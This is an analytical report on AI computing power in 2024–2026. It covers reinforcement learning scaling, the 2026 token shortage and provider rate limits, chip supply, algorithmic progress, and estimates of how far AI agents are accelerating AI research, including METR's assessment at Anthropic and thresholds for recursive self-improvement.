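In initial training, or pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

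Reinforcement learning gave a better return at the time mainly because developers had done so little of it. Suppose that it accounts for 1% of training compute and pre-training for 99%. Ten times as much reinforcement learning then raises the total by only 9%, whereas ten times as much pre-training raises it almost tenfold. The advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning takes a larger share:

| Share of reinforcement learning in training compute | Total compute after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning |
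|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times |

The method also needs less compute with a smaller model. A developer using a model with half the parameters can collect about twice as many attempts for the same compute, and the finished model takes less compute to run for users.

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's ranking of model capabilities in September 2026, but the ranking doesn't measure training compute.

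### How reinforcement learning scales

The loss formula doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where developers usually measure the share of problems a model solves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent law in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

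```
pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)
```

R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C is the compute spent so far, Cmid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 chip-hours and B equal to 1.

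| Chip-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% |

Around the midpoint, each tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points to the pass rate, but the last one adds only about three. Part of this flattening comes from the measure, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%. A developer can move on to harder problems, where the same model is still near the bottom of the curve.

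Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices raise the ceiling and others mainly change how fast a model approaches it. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Choices such as how to average the error over tokens, or how to order the problems, mostly affected speed. A method that looks best in a short trial can therefore do worse in a long one, much as Kaplan's team drew wrong conclusions about pre-training from poorly tuned small runs.

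Khatri and colleagues trained a model for 100,000 chip-hours with ScaleRL, their preferred combination, and predicted the later part of the run from the earlier part. This is a useful test because many methods become unstable in long runs. But the prediction extended the curve over a much shorter range than the scaling laws for pre-training do, and the run used less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The paper also leaves open how the ceiling depends on the size of the model or the supply of good problems.

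### Are the gains too expensive?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that developers will not be able to afford much more progress of this kind. He started from charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's score on a mathematics competition separately against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer each question. He estimated from these charts that raising the score from about 20% to 80% takes roughly 100 times as much compute per question or 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

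A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question. Ord estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. He concluded that most of the remaining gains would have to come from longer thinking.

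Reinforcement learning also costs more than pre-training for the same number of operations. A model must write a whole attempt, often thousands of tokens long, before it receives a score, and writing uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu therefore assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning in their cost estimates.

Khatri's results weaken the first step of Ord's argument. The slope Ord read from the charts reflects one developer's methods in 2024, and better methods can reach the same pass rate with less compute or raise the ceiling. But they don't remove the diminishing returns, and they can't restore the low starting point that made the first increases so cheap.

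AI models have also kept improving quickly since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is good evidence that reasoning works, but weaker evidence that it's cheap, because developers spent far more on compute over the same period.

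Lower costs per task are a more direct answer to Ord. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of lower prices and greater efficiency. Such savings let a developer offer longer thinking at the old price, but they have not reduced total demand for chips. Axios noted that usage has grown faster than the cost of computing has fallen, so total spending has kept rising.

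### Estimating the shortage of 2026

Agents call a model many times to carry out a long task, so they use far more tokens than a person asking questions does. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing only 3.4-fold.

To estimate supply, they started with the combined output of the GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6, which is between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second depending on the length of the input. They assumed that this output would grow with the chips' total arithmetic speed. Allowing for the faster growth of memory bandwidth made little difference.

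Demand is much harder to measure. Google's token traffic had grown about tenfold in a year, and the research group Exponential View estimated about the same growth for all providers combined. Emberson and Sevilla also asked how many tokens software engineers would use if they all used AI as heavily as those at two large companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which comes to about a million output tokens each per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

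```
30 million engineers × 47% who use AI daily  ≈ 14 million
at Meta's rate:   14 million × 1 million a day   ≈ 160 million tokens a second
at Apple's limit: 14 million × 25 million a day  ≈ 4 billion tokens a second
```

If demand grows tenfold each year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 a year. The time until the two meet depends on where demand starts:

| Measure of demand | Output tokens a second | Supply for similar requests | Time until they meet |
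|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic of all providers | about 560 million | 20 billion | 3.3 years |
| Engineers at Meta's rate | 160 million | 6 billion | 3.4 years |
| Engineers at Apple's limit | 4 billion | 6 billion | 5 months |

With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the chips could produce only an eighth of what engineers would want at Apple's limit. The estimate therefore fits both a shortage that had already begun and one still years away.

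The tenfold figure is uncertain for several reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens came from small models, which need much less computing power than Kimi K2.6. Longer inputs and changes in price also affect the totals. Apple's figure is an upper limit that some staff may never reach. Heavy use in early 2026 was partly due to a fashion for using as many tokens as possible. Companies have since begun to monitor AI spending and set limits for engineers, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

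The tenfold growth in traffic also isn't unmet demand, because providers processed all of those tokens. If traffic grew tenfold while the hardware's capacity grew 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of 2.9 must have come from idle chips, smaller models or more efficient serving. Emberson and Sevilla think more efficient serving made much of the growth possible. A shortage develops when these sources can no longer cover the gap between demand and hardware capacity.

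The supply estimate has two large errors that roughly cancel. It is too low because it covers chips with only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It also assumes that all those chips serve customers, whereas Anthropic uses about two-thirds of its compute for other work. If only a third of all AI chips served customers, capacity would be about 80% of the estimate.

### Hardware that suits agents

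The supply of computing power for agents' work has since turned out to be growing faster than 3.4× a year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Their combined capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold, while their combined top speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes Li's index of how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, so the index depends more on memory and the connections between chips than a measure of arithmetic speed does. By this index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, supplied 73% of the world's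 capacity for agents but only 50% of its arithmetic speed. Total capacity grew 4.6× in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1×.

If demand grew tenfold a year, it would still outgrow this supply by a factor of 2.2 a year, instead of 2.9. The index also assumes good software. In a test with Kimi K3, a newer model, the GB300 achieved about half of the calculated output. Growth in supply is also likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so total capacity should eventually grow at closer to that rate if this sales trend continues. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times.

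Providers have tried to make up some of the shortfall with cheaper memory. According to SemiAnalysis, they move parts of the cache for long conversations from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory and solid-state drives. They then have to fetch the data fast enough that the chips don't sit idle.

### Limits, cancellations and a rival's data centre

By spring 2026, customers could see the shortage. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, states that Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. That is about 23 hours of failures, compared with the 13 minutes allowed by the usual standard of 99.99%. It also reports that the software company Retool switched to OpenAI because of the outages, although its founder preferred Anthropic's model.

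Providers reacted mainly by limiting heavy users or charging them more:

- Anthropic tightened its session limits in late March and temporarily doubled allowances outside peak hours.
- GitHub introduced new limits for its programming assistant, Copilot, in April. Users who reached them had to wait or choose another model.
- OpenAI began charging business customers of its programming agent, Codex, by the token instead of by the message, and added a $100 plan for long sessions.
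- Windsurf, another programming tool, replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas.

Moving work to quieter hours gets more output from the same chips, since a provider must otherwise keep enough of them for the busiest hour. The other measures mostly determine who goes without computing power. They also keep usage below what it would have been without limits, so providers' traffic in this period understates demand.

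OpenAI went further and announced that it would close its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for programming and business tools. The website and app were due to close on 26 April and the version for software developers in September. Tokens processed through OpenAI's developer service had risen from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March. That is a rate of roughly six- to ninefold a year, somewhat below the tenfold that Emberson and Sevilla estimated.

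The shortage quickly raised the price of renting chips. An hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $2.75 in February and $4.08 in April, an increase of 48%. These are prices for immediate rental, which can rise much faster than the average price because most large customers have long contracts. Josh You estimates an increase of about 30% for the year, which is a better guide to the cost of compute as a whole.

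Anthropic's largest emergency measure was to rent computing power from a competitor. In spring 2026, it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, it would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. If that payment covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Josh You of Epoch AI thought Anthropic might still be paying a large premium.

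The agreement then grew to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once the full capacity arrives, which it expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. Unlike most of Anthropic's other large contracts, this one is easy to end. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. This lets Anthropic leave if cheaper capacity becomes available, but it also lets SpaceXAI take its chips back.

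The lease gave Anthropic working chips without a long wait, but it didn't add to the world's supply. It moved existing chips from one frontier lab to another that presumably had more paying customers for them. Anthropic has also spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it has begun buying chips to install in rented data centres instead of relying only on cloud companies.

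### Did developers choose this or have to?

Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have changed how it scaled its models more by choice than for lack of compute. Its computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and its final training runs in 2024 had used only a tenth of its research compute. It could probably have trained a larger model by giving up some experiments, but reinforcement learning offered more improvement for the money. Limited compute still affected the choice, because each token from a larger model would have cost more to serve.

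The visible effects of the 2026 shortage fell mostly on customers. There is little public evidence that a frontier lab abandoned a large training run for lack of chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was choosing which projects to shelve because it couldn't get enough compute, but the known example is Sora. The labs kept so much computing power for research that they seem to have valued better future models above immediate revenue.

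A forecasting error also caused part of the shortage. The newsletter writer taekim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic is likely to suffer for having underestimated demand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended spending less than some competitors, whom he accused of taking too much risk. Anthropic books most capacity at least a year ahead, so it had to order for the second quarter of 2026 by about the second quarter of 2025. Its revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 and rose about thirtyfold by the second quarter of 2026. Amodei had good reason to be careful, because a company that ordered enough chips for such growth and didn't achieve it could have gone bankrupt.

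Larger orders would have helped Anthropic more than the industry as a whole. Memory and packaging were already scarce, so some of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

The original prescription to increase model size and data together applies to pre-training, and reinforcement learning has let developers put off some of the pre-training compute this would require. Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started as a small share of training compute, but developers can use that advantage only once. If a developer spends 99% of its training compute on pre-training and 1% on reinforcement learning, it can increase reinforcement learning 99-fold while only roughly doubling the total. The two parts are then equal, and another 99-fold increase in reinforcement learning would take 50 times as much total compute.

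## Can researchers, human or artificial, make up for missing computing power?

A developer that cannot get more chips can look for better network designs, training procedures or data that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Such improvements are called algorithmic progress. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, a lab with a fixed stock of chips advances as fast as one that keeps its old methods and triples its computing power each year. But researchers also need chips to find better methods, and some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

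### How quickly methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error fell by about two-thirds each year. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of that compute, grew about 3× a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. The true figure may be lower, because efficiency and compute rose together and their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this could cut the total gain by a factor of ten, reducing growth to about 2.2× a year.

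These figures cover only pre-training. Estimates based on test scores also reflect later stages such as reinforcement learning, and are usually higher. Epoch AI's December 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined many tests on one scale and estimated the gain at about 6× a year, with a wide range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two more estimates for the whole training process, 3.5× and 10× a year.

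The highest figures, 16× to 60× a year, measure how quickly the cost of matching a test score falls after a model first reaches it. Catching up is easier than leading because later developers know the result is possible and can train small models on the output of larger ones. They may also tune their models to the tests. The average is also unreliable, since the rate at individual score levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. These figures help predict how soon smaller companies can match a frontier model, but they are a poor guide to how fast the frontier would advance on fixed compute.

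### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but all the changes together saved only 7.9×, because the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers raised the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

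Comparing designs at different scales closed most of the gap. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which process a text one token at a time. Nearly all current models are Transformers, which process many tokens together. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute.

The saving grows because the two designs follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one. Then

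```
compute saved by the new method  ∝  C^(1 − a/b)
```

If a were 0.08 and b were 0.10, every hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the saving by 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan's split of size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
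| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be 20×, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

This also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older design is used for comparison. If a lab trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at a constant 2× compared with an ordinary Transformer. All of the apparent growth comes from the added compute, since the lab has discovered nothing new.

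The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and the results are sensitive to small errors in the exponents. Few researchers have studied how to tune large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap, much as it corrected Kaplan's law. The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important, and still differs from the original estimate by a factor of 6.5.

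If the finding holds for future methods, a shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

```
methods help at any scale:        capability = A × T
methods need scale to be useful:  capability = min(A, T) × T
```

Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000. Under the first formula, capability rises from 1,000 to 100,000. Under the second, it stops at 10,000, and the remaining improvements are useless until the lab gets more compute.

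Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same history. Labs were paying for ever larger training runs, so researchers had reason to look for methods that suited large runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would look for methods that improve small runs, as many university groups already do. Past experience can't show how well this would work, because no leading lab has had to try it for long.

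### The compute needed to find a better method

Researchers have often made important discoveries on modest hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no training compute, mainly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and each model needed only one machine with eight chips.

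The Transformer's advantage was already visible at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77× for the compute budgets of 2017. A method whose benefit appears only in large tests would be much harder to find.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed labs have kept secret. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, which would make little sense if eight chips were enough. The number of operations used per innovation has also grown 2.5× a year, excluding innovations that used almost none, and the amount of hardware has grown 2.1× a year. On those trends, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A leading lab has a million or more, so it could keep testing new ideas if its supply stopped growing, though it would have to choose among them more carefully.

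### Complements and substitutes

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can replace chips with researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a lab that minimises its costs raises its number of chips per researcher by σ%. Economists call the two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

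```
R = (s × L^r + (1 − s) × E^r)^(1/r)      where r = (σ − 1)/σ
```

R is research output, L is research labour and E is experimental compute, each measured relative to its starting level. The weight s is labour's initial share of the cost. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^s × E^(1−s). Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, compute stays fixed and labour increases tenfold. With σ = 0.5, r is −1, and

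```
R = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8
```

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double output, because researchers spend more and more of their time waiting for chips. At 2, a large enough staff can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

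The result also depends on labour's share of costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share, ten times the labour gives only 1.4, 2.2 or 3.0 times the output, depending on how easily labour can replace compute. Labour's share has probably fallen since, because the labs' spending on compute has grown faster than their staff.

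Human researchers are also hard to add quickly. At their recent growth rates, Anthropic would take about two years to increase its staff tenfold, and OpenAI more than four. Head-counts include salespeople and lawyers, so they are only a rough guide to research labour. Labs recruit experienced researchers from each other, which adds nobody to the field. A tenfold increase in research labour across the industry within a few years would therefore have to come mostly from AI systems.

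### Why the companies' own data give two answers

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how AI companies responded to changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. When compute becomes relatively cheaper, a company should raise its compute per researcher by a larger proportion than the relative price fell if it can easily replace people with chips, and by a smaller proportion if the two are complements.

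They fitted two versions of the production function and got opposite results. Labour and compute appeared to be substitutes in the version that counted compute in plain operations, but complements in the version that allowed for the growing size of frontier models and of the experiments needed to improve them.

For example, suppose that over several years the price of a computing operation falls to a quarter relative to researchers' pay, and a lab increases its operations per researcher eightfold. Over the same period, frontier models come to need 16 times as many operations, and so do useful experiments. Each experiment then costs four times as much relative to pay, and each researcher can run only half as many.

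| | Counting operations | Counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to pay | falls to a quarter | rises fourfold |
| Amount per researcher | rises eightfold | falls by half |
| Elasticity | ln 8/ln 4 = 1.5 | ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5 |

Both columns describe the same lab. The answer depends on whether a small experiment can replace a large one, and spending data alone can't settle that. Labs also can't always buy all the chips they want at the market price, which makes estimates based on prices less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

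### Could software keep improving on a fixed stock of chips?

Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research at the research organisation Forethought, argues that limited compute need not stop an acceleration driven by better software, because better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given capability takes a third as much compute as before, the same chips can train three times as many such models. With ten times the labour and three times the experiments, research output rises 4.6-fold even at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 1.8-fold if the number of experiments stays the same.

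More capable researchers could also get more from each experiment by choosing better ideas, testing them at a smaller scale and stopping failures early. Barnett expects a shortage of compute to push researchers to do this. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, frontier-sized experiments need more compute every year. That increase would stop if a lab's total compute stopped growing, because its largest training runs would stop growing too.

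The main objection is that reducing the computation needed to train a model doesn't help if an experiment has to use a fixed number of operations. This may be true of experiments on methods whose savings grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that these savings can look modest in small runs. If researchers need large runs to judge such methods, better algorithms would make the models in those runs more capable, but the lab could still do only as many runs as before, and output would rise 1.8-fold instead of 4.6-fold. Large runs also take weeks or months, and researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. New ideas also tend to become harder to find, so the lab would need more research effort just to keep its pace.

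In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) called for direct tests of whether researchers can make up for missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which a lab would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Since this is expensive, the lab could vary the number of AI agents instead of the number of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

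The survey would probably be too imprecise. With equal weights, doubling the staff multiplies output by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 1.46 if it is 2, and few managers could reliably guess the difference. A tenfold change in staff would clearly separate the two cases, which is a good reason to run the experiment with AI agents.

### AI systems as research staff

Labs already use AI systems for much of their research work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In a test by Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview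 made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

The use of AI agents is growing much faster than any human staff could. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Running these models takes chips away from experiments or other work, so AI labour also competes for scarce compute.

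More agents don't always produce more progress. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, apparently because they had used up the easy improvements. But the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and newer models may get further.

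The best outside evidence on a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staff and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

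Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, at a rough guess 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

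A rough conversion shows how large this change would be. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, that is, when its natural logarithm rises by 1. If compute grows 4× a year and methods improve 3× a year, then

```
yearly growth:       ln 4 + ln 3 = 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.49
index points:        6.5 × 2.49 ≈ 16 a year
twice as fast:       2 × 2.49 = 4.97
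left for methods:    4.97 − 1.39 = 3.58, or 36× a year
```

The 16 points are fairly close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured. But to double that pace without faster growth in compute, methods would have to improve 36× a year, far more than any estimate for the frontier. Part of the measured acceleration may therefore be an artefact of the index. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR accepts that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

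Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls in October, saying on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the wording of its questions.

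Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret that evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. But METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

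METR found no major obstacle in methods, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, having changed its mind several times during the work. The assessment also does not show what would happen with less compute, because Anthropic's supply of it was growing quickly throughout.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

AI systems that speed up research help produce better AI systems, which may speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this loop would keep accelerating progress even if human staff and compute stopped growing. Fully automating research would not guarantee this acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

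Their calculation starts from the size of one step. If an index point takes 1/6.5 of a unit of logarithmic growth, a lab with fixed compute has to raise its algorithmic efficiency by about 15% to gain one point. In the past, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about 3× a year, so a steady 1% rise in efficiency took a 1% rise in effort. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if each new index point makes research at least 15% more productive:

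```
threshold = growth of research effort / (growth of efficiency × 6.5)
          = ln 3 / (ln 3 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15
```

One estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before studies had shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so the loop falls short of the threshold.

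The threshold depends heavily on how fast methods improve. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that rate, still assuming that research effort grew 3× a year.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (small scale, from Gundlach's results) | 42% |
| 2.5× (frontier scale, from Gundlach's results) | 18% |
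| 3× | 15% |
| 6× | 9% |
| 10× | 7% |

If methods improve 6× a year, a gain of 9% per point is about enough, and at 10× a year the loop would already be strong enough. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore differ enough to reverse the conclusion.

However, 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research output rises less than staff productivity because experiments also need chips. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays fixed, quadrupling labour gives the following results.

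| Elasticity | Research output | Gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 3% |
| 1 | 2 times | 4% |
| 2 | 2.25 times | 5% |

All of these fall below the lowest threshold. METR's findings point to a stronger effect, at least while compute is growing. The gain per point is probably also rising, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concludes from METR's report that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, may be less than a year away. That projection assumes the recent acceleration continues and no bottleneck appears. METR's wide range and the calculation above give little support for such a precise date.

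An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in training, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces total compute to 55% of its original level, a gain of 1.8×, and further work on it can't raise the gain above 2×. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If software already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, better software can at most double the chip's output.

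Progress may remain concentrated in tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Better performance on these tasks could speed up the search for better algorithms without improving a model's judgement in other work. Revenue from more useful AI can pay for more chips and relieve part of the compute shortage, but developers still have to wait for factories to make the chips and for the power and buildings needed to run them.

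## If computing power grows more slowly, how much does AI progress slow?

If chip factories, power companies or investors cannot keep up, the leading labs' computing power will still grow each year, but more slowly. The effect on their models' progress would depend on how closely capability has followed compute so far. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a rule that if the growth rate of a lab's compute halves, so does the growth rate of the length of tasks its models can do.

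The measure of capability here is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, METR finds how long human experts take on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

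### From more compute to longer tasks

The rule comes from two equations. Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experimental compute and A is algorithmic efficiency.

```
Y = F(A × C)
increase in A per year  ∝  A^(1 − β) × E^λ
```

In the first equation, doubling the efficiency of methods helps as much as doubling training compute. The unknown function F converts the product of efficiency and compute into a task length. In the second equation, experiments produce better methods. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends on experiments, not staff.

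Dividing the second equation by A shows that A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, which means that A^β grows as fast as E^λ. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when A × C rises by 1%, then

```
growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E
growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)
```

A lab that always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion increases both at the same rate, so

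```
growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute
```

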